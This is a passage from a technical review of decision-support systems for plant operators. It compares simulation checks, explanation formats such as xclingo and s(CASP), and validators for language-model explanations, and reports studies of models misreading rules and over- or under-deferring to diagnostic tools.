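A detailed simulation can supply the sizes and times that planning rules and flow models lack. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested this on a simulated chemical plant that makes acetone and purifies it by distillation. Language models proposed actions, such as starting a spare pump or changing a temperature target. Each of the 20 scenarios contained one to three faults, and without intervention, 18 ended in a plant stop.

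The experiment compared five ways of checking a proposal before carrying it out. One accepted anything the plant's interface allowed, and another had the same language model review the proposal. A third, the simulation check, ran the proposal for 30 minutes on a copy of the plant. It preferred actions that restored normal operation without crossing a safety limit or causing a serious new alarm. If none did, it chose the best action that improved on doing nothing.

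The fourth check used fixed rules. The model had to submit a record naming its evidence, the hazard, the steps of the relevant procedure and, for riskier actions, a plan for recovery. A program compared the evidence with a trusted log and did not count the model's own diagnosis as evidence. The fifth check added a 30-minute simulation to these rules.

The table shows the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios. In the first column of results, a language model also diagnosed the faults and could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the other columns, a program with fixed rules diagnosed them, and the model acted at the first sign of trouble and again only after a new serious alarm or pump failure.

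| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second opinion | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Simulation clearly helped the model that kept intervening but made little difference elsewhere. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so differences of one or two stops mean little. In four scenarios the condenser had lost most of its cooling and none of the single actions they evaluated could have kept the plant within its limits, so the right advice was to call for help.

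The fixed rules helped the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the most. When a single pump failed, the model did nothing without the rules but started the spare pump within two and a half minutes with them. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that filling in the record and getting feedback on it may have helped the model find a usable action, although their experiment cannot separate this from the effect of rejecting bad proposals.

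One scenario shows why a recommended action should come with its expected effects. A drum that collects liquid from the distillation column was leaking, and the model, without a simulation check, lowered the target for the drum's level. The controller then drew off more liquid, and the plant stopped at about minute 23 instead of minute 46. The simulation check led to reducing the plant's throughput and the demand for liquid from the drum instead, which kept the plant running until the leak ended.

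The test favoured simulation because the copy matched the plant exactly, which no real simulator does, and the plant was paused while the program decided. After one pump failure, the plant stopped within seven minutes if nobody intervened. A separate test took two minutes to detect the same fault, and a decision with simulation took more than five and a half minutes on average with Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B, so in a running plant the answer could have come too late.

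### Knowing when the simulation no longer applies

NAMAC, a system under development for nuclear plants, also bases its recommendations on simulations, using digital twins that use machine learning. *Trustworthiness of Digital-Twin-based Automation Technology in Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (Athe, Cittadino and colleagues, 2025) gives as one reason to trust these recommendations a *discrepancy checker*, which warns the operator when the plant is in a state that the digital twins' training did not cover. This warning belongs among the risks listed in a recommendation, because the predicted effects may be wrong in such a state.

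Earlier versions of the checker used a limited set of rules and could explain little. Athe and colleagues want the new version to explain why the system recommends a particular action in a given situation. They build a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, from the knowledge used to create the digital twins, and a language model uses the graph to write the explanation. They have published the design but no test results.

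Explanations drawn from the graph may not be faithful, because the graph holds what the builders knew about the plant, whereas the recommendation comes from running the digital twins on current data. An explanation could therefore give a sound engineering reason for an action that the system chose on other grounds. Adding the predicted outcomes of the recommended action and its alternatives would bring the explanation closer to the system's actual reasoning.

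### Letting a language model choose from the rules

Many monitoring systems have rules for detecting a problem but none for fixing it, so a technician who receives an alert has to decide what to inspect. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can fill this gap. They started with 118 rules that engineers had written for 16 types of equipment, mostly for heating and cooling buildings, together with the causes or repairs the engineers associated with each rule.

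A program turned these rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. It first split each rule into the separate sets of conditions that would trigger it, so "(A or B) and C" became "A and C" and "B and C". Most questions ask which option best accounts for the conditions, with wrong answers taken from other rules. The rest list causes or repairs from the rule plus one from another rule, and ask which does not fit.

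De Silva and colleagues tested 29 models. The table gives the average score across equipment types for the top three.

| Model | Standard version | Version with up to ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.7% |

The ranking of the three models is not meaningful. Questions from the same rule are so similar that the test provides only about 130 independent observations, too few to distinguish the models. Newer models have since replaced all three.

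Nine engineering practitioners answered 40 of the questions and averaged 45 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. The four who had worked with air handling units or chillers did no better than the others. None had the specialist qualifications of the people who wrote the rules, so this is not a comparison with experts.

To test further whether the models had reasoned about the conditions, De Silva and colleagues reversed the comparisons in each rule, so that "above 80 degrees" became "below 80 degrees", and added the option "None of the above", which was now correct. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the old answer 63 percent of the time and the correct one only 21 percent. None of the eight models in this test chose the correct answer more than 24 percent of the time. In a control room, a model making this kind of error would recommend the remedy for high pressure when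 the pressure was low. A rule engine cannot make this error because it evaluates the comparison.

A model can also misunderstand the purpose of a rule. In one question, a pump's motor had been running at constant speed although the pressure was well off its target. Another model, Mistral Large, blamed the pressure sensors and gave a fluent justification. An expert rated the justification 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, explaining that the rule was meant to catch a motor that should be changing speed but isn't, perhaps because someone had left it in manual mode. The conditions in the question did not state that purpose, so the model had to guess it.

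## Choosing between a graph, a tree, a list and a sentence

At second 901 of the Three Mile Island replay, the system inferred that steam had formed in primary loop A because the pressure was 1,213 psi and water at the loop's temperature boils below 1,258 psi. Hanna and colleagues draw this derivation as an explanation graph, but it would also fit in an indented tree or a single sentence. With some extra knowledge, an engineer could turn it into a list of possible causes.

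### The steam conclusion in four forms

The *graph*, slightly simplified, looks like this:

```
                   steam in loop A
                /         |         \
       pressure        inlet         saturation pressure
       1,213 psi    temperature      1,258 psi
```

A graph shows each fact once, however many conclusions depend on it. Suppose the system also used the pressure reading to conclude that the relief valve was stuck open. Lines from both conclusions would meet at that reading, and an operator could see that one faulty sensor would undermine both. But a large graph has many crossing lines and no obvious reading order, so it suits an engineer checking the model or reviewing an event better than an operator responding to one.

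An *indented tree* has an order:

```
Steam in loop A at second 901
    Pressure: 1,213 psi
    Inlet temperature
    Saturation pressure at that temperature: 1,258 psi
```

In a tree, each indentation means "because", so the operator can read down as far as necessary and stop. The drawback is that a tree can repeat the same fact. In an example from *Explanation Graphs for Stable Models of Labelled Logic Programs* (Cabalar and Muñiz, 2023), `p` supports `q`, and the two together support `r`. The graph contains `p` once, but the tree for `r` contains it twice. If `p` were a pressure reading, the operator could mistake it for two pieces of evidence. A tree would suit an operator who has a minute to check a conclusion before acting on it.

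A *ranked list* answers a different question, namely what could be behind the report of steam:

| Rank | Candidate | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relief valve stuck open | The pressure kept falling after the command to close | The panel light suggests that the valve closed |
| 2 | Cooling after the reactor trip | The reactor tripped at second 11 | The pressure is still low almost 15 minutes later |
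| 3 | Thermometer reads too high | An error of five degrees would be enough | None, since the model has only one thermometer for this loop |

The derivation doesn't contain most of this table, so someone has to supply the candidates, their links to the evidence and a way to rank them. The ranking depends on how much weight each piece of evidence gets. A program that trusted the misleading panel light might put the stuck valve last. A list hides the reasoning behind each entry, but it would help an operator decide what to check next.

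The program writes the *sentence* by inserting numbers into a fixed template: "Steam is forming in primary loop A because the pressure is 1,213 psi, and water at this temperature boils below 1,258 psi." An operator can read it in seconds when it appears next to an alarm. But it sounds equally certain whether or not the thermometer works, and it would be unreadable if it had to explain five or six steps of reasoning.

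Experiments give little support for choosing one form over another. *In the Head of the Beholder* reports four studies of logical proofs in various formats, including text and trees. Most participants preferred short tree-shaped proofs, but this preference did not affect how well they understood the proofs. Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) write that such studies have rarely led to firm quantitative conclusions, whether the participants were logic researchers or random internet users. Plant operators might respond differently.

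### Attaching sentences to rules with xclingo

Engineers can write the sentences directly into the plant model. The tool xclingo, which Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz (2020), in *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming*, describe, reads them from comments that begin with `%!`. The solver ignores comments, so the sentences cannot change a diagnosis. With shorter names, the steam rule could look like this:

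```
%!trace_rule {"Steam in loop A at second %: the pressure is too low",T}
steam(loop_a,T) :- temperature(D,T), pressure(P,T),
    saturation(D,S), P<S.

%!trace {"The pressure is % psi",P} pressure(P,T).
%!trace {"Water at this temperature boils below % psi",S} saturation(D,S).
%!show_trace steam(loop_a,901).
```

`trace_rule` attaches a sentence to the rule below it, `trace` attaches one to an atom wherever it occurs, and `show_trace` selects the conclusion to explain. xclingo replaces each `%` inside the quotation marks with a value and prints a tree:

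```
|__Steam in loop A at second 901: the pressure is too low
| |__The pressure is 1213 psi
| |__Water at this temperature boils below 1258 psi
```

The first line now states the comparison that readers of the graph had to make themselves. The inlet temperature is missing because no sentence was written for it, and xclingo skips any step without one. This keeps trees short, but here it hides the reading most worth checking, since a small error in it could produce a false report of steam. Adding a `trace` line for the inlet temperature would restore it.

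Sentences can also show which parts of an explanation are guesses. Cabalar and colleagues explain why a bulb stays dark after someone closes a switch. Their program finds three possible explanations: a power surge, a broken bulb, or both. In one tree, the relay is not working because it has been damaged, and the line below reads "Hypothesis: there has been a power surge". The label "Hypothesis" means that no sensor detected the surge. A plant model could label an assumed valve fault in the same way.

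xclingo does not check whether a sentence is true. A sample program about drunk drivers on Ecosyste.ms' *xclingo* page attaches the words "was drunk" to every recorded alcohol level, including a level of 5 for a driver the program finds innocent. The mistake stays hidden because the explanation of that driver's innocence doesn't use the alcohol level. In a plant model, a wrong sentence could go unnoticed in the same way until an unusual event brought it onto the screen.

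### Cutting steps out

When an explanation skips a step, it joins the steps above and below directly, which can produce nonsense. One of Cabalar and Muñiz's programs treats people as single unless it can prove that they are married. Its explanation of why Brad is single could include the line "brad wed angelina in 2014". The program used the wedding record only to establish that Brad was a person, but that step had no sentence to display, so the wedding appeared directly under the conclusion.

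Version 2 of xclingo solves this with `mute`, which removes a chosen atom and the steps beneath it from the explanation. Muting the step about being a person removed the wedding from the explanation. It also reduced the number of explanations from 32 to one, because several of the single people had been married more than once and any of their weddings could have supported that step.

A related command, `mute_body`, hides the conditions of a single rule. In a plant model, it could hide a serious weakness. At second 1,201, the replayed system mistakenly advised opening a feedwater valve after inferring from a shortage of water that the valve was closed. If an engineer had applied `mute_body` to the rule behind that doubtful inference, the operator would have read only that the valve was closed and should be opened, not that the system had inferred the closure from the shortage.

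xclingo always leaves out conditions that contain `not`. Cabalar and Muñiz defend this with the example of a lamp that someone switches on at step 0. If a user asks at step 100 why the lamp is on, an explanation with all the negative conditions might list every way in which nobody switched it off.

Sometimes an explanation needs to include a negative condition. Eiter and colleagues use a program in which an old donkey is sold unless it is a musician, and is a musician unless it is sold. To explain why the donkey was sold, xASP2 shows the assumption that it is not a musician. xclingo shows only that it is an old donkey, so a reader would not suspect that the program also allows an outcome in which it is not sold.

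### Working back from the question with s(CASP)

The system s(CASP) includes negative conditions, but only those that the answer needs. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, use backward chaining, as MYCIN did:

1. Chain backwards from the question until each chain reaches a fact.
2. For a condition with `not`, use a *dual rule*, which states when an atom fails. If steam requires both a temperature reading and a low pressure, there is no evidence of steam when the reading is missing, or when the reading is there but the pressure is not low.
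3. If a goal leads back to itself through an even number of `not` conditions, accept it as an assumption. If the number is odd, reject it as a contradiction.
4. Check that the result violates none of the model's constraints.

The steps that succeed form the tree. Unlike an off-line justification, it records how the system reached its answer.

To make the tree readable, s(CASP) translates `:-` as "because", a comma as "and", and `not` as "there is no evidence that". Engineers can supply the rest. The small program from earlier, in which either an open relief valve or ordinary cooling explains a falling pressure, needs three patterns:

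```
#pred falling :: 'the pressure is falling'.
#pred open    :: 'the relief valve is open'.
#pred cooling :: 'the loop is only cooling down'.
```

If an operator asks whether the valve is open, the answer should read roughly as follows:

```
the relief valve is open, because
    the pressure is falling, and
    there is no evidence that the loop is only cooling down, because
        the pressure is falling, justified above, and
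        it is assumed that the relief valve is open.
```

The last line shows that the argument is circular. The valve is open if the loop isn't just cooling down, and the program rules out cooling by assuming that the valve is open. An operator who read this far would know to look for independent evidence. xclingo would print only that the valve is open because the pressure is falling.

"There is no evidence that" is also more accurate than "not". If the thermometer on loop A sent no reading, s(CASP) could explain that there is no evidence of steam because there is no temperature reading.

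Arias and colleagues tried s(CASP) on a program that encodes nearly 80 pages of rules to recommend treatments for chronic heart failure. s(CASP)'s explanation for choosing an ACE inhibitor, a common heart drug, included the lack of evidence that the patient was pregnant or had a history of angioedema, a dangerous swelling. xclingo's explanation left out both conditions, which a doctor might want to check.

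s(CASP) took 0.35 seconds and xclingo almost two minutes. The program had 1,024 answer sets because treatments irrelevant to the question could be either chosen or not, and xclingo processed all of them. That was the first version of xclingo. Version 2 computes explanations on request and by default prints one explanation of one answer set.

### How much to leave out

Both tools let the engineer control the length of an explanation. s(CASP) has three levels of detail and can produce web pages where the reader expands one branch at a time. *Evonne* (2022) describes a similar display for logical proofs, with buttons that hide part of a proof or reveal the previous step, and a small map of the whole proof. In *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022), ten people who often worked with such logics compared several proofs. Those who preferred a shorter proof mostly said it gave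 a better overview, but opinions varied enough that the developers kept all their methods for generating proofs.

Hiding steps until someone asks for them is fairly safe, because they remain available. Removing them permanently requires a test of what is irrelevant. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) proposes one for ASP. An engineer chooses a set of cases and simplifies the program by deleting or merging details. The simplification is acceptable if, in every chosen case, the simplified program's answer sets match the original program's answer sets with the same details deleted or merged.

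In their example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves. All the flowers in the set have spiky leaves, so the explanation can *omit* that condition. Flowers that live in water or in mud need water, so the explanation can *group* the two habitats as "water or mud".

Grouping could also merge the two graphs for the feedwater advice at second 1,201 into one that says "the condensate or feedwater pump tripped".

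To find out whether such changes help people, Saribatur and colleagues recruited participants online and randomly assigned them to four kinds of explanation. The participants learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti, each described by six attributes. For each type, they saw two examples with text explanations based on xclingo's output. They then classified six new examples without explanations.

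| Explanation | Participants | Accuracy compared with full version | Answer time compared with full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19 | – | – |
| Grouped | 19 | Higher (p = 0.009) | No significant difference |
| With omissions | 15 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Grouped, with omissions | 44 | Higher (p = 0.016) | Faster (p = 0.018) |

Saribatur and colleagues conclude that grouping improves understanding and that omission reduces mental effort, which they measured by answer time. The evidence for grouping is more direct, because grouping alone raised accuracy. Omission made answers significantly faster only when combined with grouping. Answers were also faster with this combination than with grouping alone (p = 0.017), which suggests that omission caused the gain in speed. The groups were small and uneven, and the overall effect on accuracy only just reached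 significance (p = 0.049). The paper reports 99 participants, but the groups add up to 97.

Neither change made people significantly more confident or led them to rate the explanations as more useful. A designer who chooses between formats by asking operators which they like might therefore miss a real improvement.

The task was also very different from control-room work. The participants learned a rule from examples and applied it when the explanation was no longer visible, under no pressure and with nothing at stake. An operator has the explanation on the screen and needs to judge whether a particular diagnosis is right.

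For a plant, the choice of cases is the greatest risk. Suppose the rule is that a high level in the pressurizer means a full primary loop, provided there is no steam in the core. The steam condition would hold in every case of normal operation, so the test on those cases alone would allow an engineer to omit it. That condition failed at Three Mile Island. The cases would have to include accidents, even ones that have never happened at that plant.

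### Several candidates on a control-room screen

In *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, Cho and Lee (2026) present a control-room screen that combines several of these forms to help operators identify an abnormal condition and choose the right procedure for it. The diagnoses come from machine-learning models, but a rule-based system could use much of the same layout.

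Because different faults can have overlapping symptoms, Cho and Lee want operators to compare several candidate conditions instead of receiving a single verdict. The screen has two navigation bars and five panels:

| Panel | Always visible | After a click |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The most likely condition and its procedure number | Other candidates, with confidence levels |
| Time margin | Colour-coded time until the plant trips | The variables that could cause the trip |
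| Contributions | A plant diagram with the systems that most influenced the diagnosis in red, orange or yellow | Key variables of the chosen system |
| Verification | Whether each condition for starting the procedure is true or false, and any sensor faults | Current values and limits |
| Details | – | Readings and trend graphs for the selected item |

In the example on Cho and Lee's slides, the diagnosis is a rising water level in the condenser's hotwell, where condensed steam collects.

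The verification panel comes closest here to giving evidence for and against a diagnosis. If the screen names a condition but two of the four criteria for its procedure are false, the operator has a specific reason to doubt the diagnosis. The coloured diagram is weaker evidence because a system shown in red had a large influence on the model's answer, but the fault may be somewhere else.

The alternatives are also less prominent than the aim suggests. The operator first sees one condition in a yellow box and has to click on it to find the others. An operator who is busy or finds the first answer convincing may never click. Showing the second candidate next to the first would take little space.

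Cho and Lee expect the layout to reduce mental effort and support faster, more accurate judgements, but they have not tested it with operators. They plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure operators' awareness of the situation, response times and diagnostic accuracy.

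## Having a language model word the answer and checking what it writes

With xclingo or a fixed template, an engineer has to write a sentence for every rule that an operator might ask about. A language model can write those sentences instead. The diagnostic system still makes the diagnosis, and the model puts the conclusion and its evidence into plain English, as PRO-AID's question-answering agent did. But the model may add something the system never concluded, such as a different cause, a wrong number or an unsuitable action. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) describes a program that checks the text for these errors before an operator sees it.

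### Detectors that reach the verdict

When a tank's level reading suddenly drops, the tank may be draining, the gauge may be failing, or a communication fault may have corrupted the value on its way to the control room. Klymenko calls these a process change, an instrument fault and data-path corruption, and each needs a different response.

Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, describes the detectors that tell them apart. Several statistical tests watch the readings from a sensor. When one of them fires, the program collects evidence for 40 more readings and then goes through an ordered list of if-then rules. The first rule that matches gives the verdict. For a single sensor, the list looks roughly like this:

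| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Missing or impossible values, or an exact repeat of earlier readings | Data path |
| Readings stuck at one value or at a ceiling | Instrument |
| Much more noise than usual, with little change in level | Instrument |
| A few isolated outliers, with little change in level | Data path |
| A change in level faster than the process allows | Instrument |
| A change in level at a plausible speed that has settled | Process |
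| A change in level that is still going on after 240 readings | Undetermined |

### Six rules for the text

The language model receives the verdict, the evidence and a list of eight possible next checks, two for each verdict. It has to reply with the cause, a short explanation and one of the checks. The program shows this reply to the operator only if it passes six rules:

1. **Format.** The reply is a single object in JSON, a structured text format, with the three required fields.
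2. **Cause.** The stated cause is the detectors' verdict.
3. **Numbers.** Every number in the explanation matches a number in the facts, allowing for rounding.
4. **Next check.** The recommended check is one of those listed for the verdict.
5. **No contradiction.** No sentence asserts another cause. The program searches for set phrases and ignores them if the sentence negates them.
6. **Length.** The explanation has at most 80 words.

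For the third rule, a number *x* written with *d* decimal places passes if the facts contain some number *a* such that

|*x* − *a*| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

A number written to one decimal place may be off by up to 0.05. If the change in the facts is 7.43, the model may therefore write "7.4", which is off by 0.03, but not "7.5", which is off by 0.07.

The steam at Three Mile Island shows how this test would work on a plant model. At second 901, the pressure was 1,213 psi, below the saturation pressure of 1,258 psi.

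| Text | Result | Is the text right? |
|---|---|---|
| "The pressure is 1,213 psi" | Passes | Yes |
| "The pressure is about 1,200 psi" | Fails | Yes |
| "The pressure is 45 psi too low" | Fails, unless the facts happen to contain 45 | Yes |
| "The pressure is 1,258 psi, and water boils below 1,213 psi" | Passes | No |

The last sentence swaps the two pressures, so it describes water that is not boiling. It passes because the test checks only that a number occurs in the facts, not what the number measures. Klymenko found two real examples of this problem, in which the model gave the 40 seconds the detectors took to reach a verdict as how long a reading had been stuck.

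If a reply breaks a rule or the model fails to answer, the operator instead gets a fixed template with the verdict and its meaning, two pieces of evidence, the times and a suitable check. The template always follows the rules, so the operator never sees a text that breaks them, whichever model the system uses.

Klymenko simulated 40 failures of the model's server, and the template appeared every time, within 10.3 seconds. The server had 3 seconds per attempt in that test, but up to 300 seconds in total in the main experiment, which would be far too long in an emergency. A control room could avoid the wait by showing the template immediately and replacing it when the model's text arrives, as Klymenko suggests.

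### What got through

Klymenko tested the program on 260 incidents from simulations of a water tank and a heated vessel, 20 for each of 13 types of fault. Four language models, run on a single graphics card, explained each incident. One model was run twice, using different software each time, which brought the total to 1,300 explanations. The program accepted 1,296 of them, and the other four lacked a closing brace. The prompt had included the rules, and the explanations almost always followed them.

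An explanation could pass the rules without being informative. The smallest model mostly repeated the definition of the cause. The largest quoted a measurement in about two thirds of its explanations but took 15 seconds to write each explanation.

| Model | Parameters | Explanations that quote a measurement | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 14% | 0.23 s |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 15% | 0.47 s |
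| Mistral | 7 billion | 45% | 0.61 s |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 65% | 14.7 s |

Klymenko read a random sample of 50 accepted explanations to see whether they were faithful, and judged that 46 were. The smaller Qwen2.5 model wrote the other four. In three, it described growing noise as a bias, which is a constant offset, and in one it described a sudden jump as "bias or drift". All four passed because they correctly named the instrument as the cause, but they could send a technician looking for the wrong defect.

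Klymenko built the system and was the only person to rate its output. A second person might have rated some of it differently, and no operator judged whether the explanations were useful.

### Letting the model decide

Klymenko also gave the models the same evidence without the verdict and asked them to name the cause. The models were right in 47 to 59 percent of the incidents, and the detectors in 90 percent. When given only the raw readings, the models were right in 5 to 41 percent, and two of them named the instrument as the cause almost every time.

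These results support leaving the verdict to the detectors when the alternative is a small model. They give little evidence about the strongest models, because the four tested had only 3 to 32 billion parameters. The comparison also favoured the detectors. Klymenko had designed the incidents to test the detectors and included only those they had detected. The detectors could also use information that the written evidence only summarised, such as how fast the process can change.

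Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, had seven much more capable models diagnose 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. Each run was either normal or had one of five faults. The models first worked from a numerical summary of the plant's 52 variables, then from the same summary plus the diagnosis of a conventional statistical classifier, which was right in 83.3 percent of the runs.

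On average, the models on their own were right in 64.7 percent of the runs, and in 77.4 percent when they were given the tool's diagnosis. An operator would still have done better to read the tool's output directly.

The last two columns below cover the runs in which only one of the two, the model or the tool, was right at first.

| Model | Correct alone | Correct with the tool | Accepted the tool's correction | Kept its own correct answer |
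|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.7% | 84.0% | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7% | 82.0% | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.7% | 78.0% | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.7% | 74.7% | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.7% | 72.0% | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 62.0% | 68.0% | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 |

Only Claude Sonnet 5 beat the tool, by one run out of 150, and did so by nearly always copying the tool's answer. Claude Opus 5.5 never accepted a correction. In 92.8 percent of cases, either the model or the tool was right, so a model that always chose correctly between them would have beaten the tool by more than nine points.

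The models' most common failure was rejecting a correct diagnosis, which they did in 140 of 295 cases. They gave up a correct answer of their own in only 15 of 99. Telling them not to defer automatically to either source left the average at 76.1 percent. When Kim also reminded them of their earlier answer, the average fell to 72.2 percent. Kim also ran four of the models with more reasoning. They improved by 5.2 points without the tool but by only 2.2 points with it, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

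The prompt may have contributed to this by describing the tool's diagnosis as "not itself physical evidence", which Kim acknowledges could have led the models to discount it. Kim also chose a tool that made enough mistakes for a model to correct.

Some of the models' resistance to the tool was useful. The tool reported a fault in 14 of the 25 normal runs, and when a model had correctly judged such a run to be normal, it usually kept its answer. In a plant, a model that made the final diagnosis might therefore reduce false alarms but miss more real faults. An operator could not see that trade-off from the model's average score.

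The way the evidence is presented also affects how often a model abandons a correct diagnosis after a wrong suggestion. In a separate test on bearing vibrations, Kim told the models that an engineer suspected a particular fault, which was the wrong one. The models abandoned about 34 percent of their correct diagnoses when they had a general summary of the vibrations, and about 10 percent when the summary gave the frequencies to expect from each kind of damage. Both figures allow for answers that would have changed without the suggestion. For the chemical plant, grouping the same measurements by subsystem did not help.

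### Other ways to constrain the text

Klymenko's program checks the text after the model has written it. Other systems rely more on the model's input or training.

In *Automating Cause–Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, Vyas, Gill and Mercangöz (2026) use a program to build a table from a knowledge graph of the plant. Each row links a piece of equipment to a fault, its symptom and cause, the required action and the operating mode. GPT-4o mini receives one row at a time and turns it into a short text for operators. In the prompt, they instruct the model not to invent equipment or thresholds.

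In *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework*, Marandi, Hu and Modarres (2025) use a model of an auxiliary feedwater system. When an operator asks what would happen if a tank failed, GPT-4 selects a program that traces the failure through the model, then puts the program's result into words.

Shyalika, Patel and Sheth (2026), in *IndustryAssetEQA*, give the language model more freedom by letting it write the answer itself, but it has to cite the sensor data and records it used. A verifier compares these citations with the stored data, and a safety gate sends doubtful answers to a person.

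In *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a neural network to diagnose bearing faults. They trained a separate 7-billion-parameter language model to write the reports, using about 300 examples meant to stay within the evidence.

The tests of these systems measured different things:

| Test | Result | Judge |
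|---|---|---|
| Vyas and colleagues: operator texts for 15 table rows | No invented equipment or faults | Not stated |
| Marandi and colleagues: inputs to the programs and searches for 60 questions | 96 to 100% valid when GPT-4 had understood the type of question | Not stated |
| Shyalika and colleagues: severe overclaims in answers to 22 questions | 2%, against 28% for a language model alone | Ten experts who did not know which system wrote each answer |
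| Chen and colleagues: unsupported claims in 200 reports | 2% after training, against 10 to 12% with detailed prompts | Raters who did not know which model wrote each report |

The result for the table rows is the weakest evidence about text, because the paper gives no criteria for its "qualitative evaluation". Its automatic checks covered formal rules that the model wrote from the same rows, not the sentences for operators. A practical advantage of this design is that the rows do not change from minute to minute, so engineers can read every text before the plant uses it.

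In the test by Marandi and colleagues, GPT-4 usually chose the right program and gave it the right inputs. They did not evaluate how it worded the answers, so it could still have misreported the results. They also used GPT-4 to build the feedwater model from a written description. They compared five versions with the description by hand and found an average of about two wrong logical links out of 33 per version.

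One wrong link can reverse an answer. In their example, the system needs all three of its water tanks. If two tanks have a 99 percent chance of working and the third has a 10 percent chance, the chance that all three work is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.10, or about 10 percent. If the model mistakenly recorded that any one tank was enough, the program would calculate 1 − (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.90), or 99.99 percent. GPT-4 could then accurately report that the program had found almost no risk.

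The experts' ratings of IndustryAssetEQA compare a complete system with a language model that lacked the stored sensor data, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the checks. Removing only the requirement to cite evidence is a better test of the checks. When Shyalika and colleagues did this, the share of explanations that another language model judged to follow from the evidence fell from 72 to 42 percent.

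IndustryAssetEQA also answers questions about how an action would change the risk of failure. With GPT-4o mini, 88 percent of these answers gave the same direction of change as the system's own risk model. This measures whether the text reports the risk model's output faithfully, not whether the action would reduce the risk.

When writing the bearing reports, the untrained model copied every number from the evidence correctly, even with the simplest prompt. But 18 percent of its reports contained unsupported claims, and 10 percent contained invented quantities. Klymenko's number test would catch most invented quantities, but not a phrase such as "consistent with resonance behavior", which the model added to one report without any evidence of resonance.

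Three specialists in vibration and maintenance also compared 100 pairs of reports. For technical accuracy, they gave an average of 4.5 out of 5 to the trained model's reports and 3.5 to those written from a detailed prompt.

### A faithful explanation of a wrong verdict

In 26 of Klymenko's 260 incidents, the detectors did not identify the true cause. Every accepted explanation of these incidents still gave the detectors' verdict, because the rule about causes requires it. If a model had named the true cause, the program would have discarded the model's text and shown a template with the detectors' wrong verdict.

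At least four of the 26 verdicts were "undetermined", which does not mislead anyone. Most of the others probably came from drifting sensors that the detectors reported as process changes. The 260 incidents included 20 drifts. In the full set of simulations, the detectors picked up 207 drifts using one sensor, and attributed 176 to the process and only two to the instrument.

Better detectors could not solve this with the same readings. A reading *y* is the sum of the true value *x*, the sensor's bias *b* and random noise *n*:

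*y* = *x* + *b* + *n*

The sum *x* + *b* grows by the same amount whether the tru​e temperature (*x*) rises by a tenth of a degree every minute or the thermometer's error (*b*) does, so you can't tell from the readings which of the two has changed.

In one incident, the larger Qwen2.5 model wrote that a vessel's temperature had changed at a plausible rate, "indicating a genuine process change". If the thermometer had been drifting, the same sentence would still have passed all six rules, because the measurement would be in the facts, the cause would match the mistaken verdict, and the recommended check would come from the list for process changes. An operator who read "genuine" could reasonably think that someone had ruled out a faulty thermometer. The real measurement and plausible reason would make the error more convincing.

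The same could have happened at Three Mile Island. At second 1,201, the replayed system advised opening a feedwater valve that was already open. A language model given this output could have written: "The auxiliary feedwater block valve on loop A is closed. The steam generator holds 20 centimetres of water, below the minimum of 30. Open the valve." Both numbers are correct, and the text matches the system's conclusion. But it reads as if an instrument had shown that the valve was closed, when the system had only inferred it.

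Letting the language models overrule the detectors' verdict would not have helped in Klymenko's test. The smaller Qwen2.5 model named the true cause in nine of the 26 incidents the detectors had got wrong, but it also contradicted them in 89 of the 234 they had got right. The other three models corrected one incident each.

Klymenko got much better results by adding a second sensor that measured how fast the true value was changing. The detectors then correctly identified 198 of the 213 drifts they detected. Where a plant has no such sensor, the evidence given to the language model could include the sentence "A drifting thermometer would produce the same readings." The rule against contradictions would then have to allow the model to mention that possibility. At present, the rule clearly allows this only for undetermined verdicts.

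Wrong verdicts would probably be more common in a real plant than in these simulations. When Klymenko added artificial faults to recordings from a water-circulation rig, the detectors found 81 percent of the faults and identified the cause of 84.5 percent of those they found.

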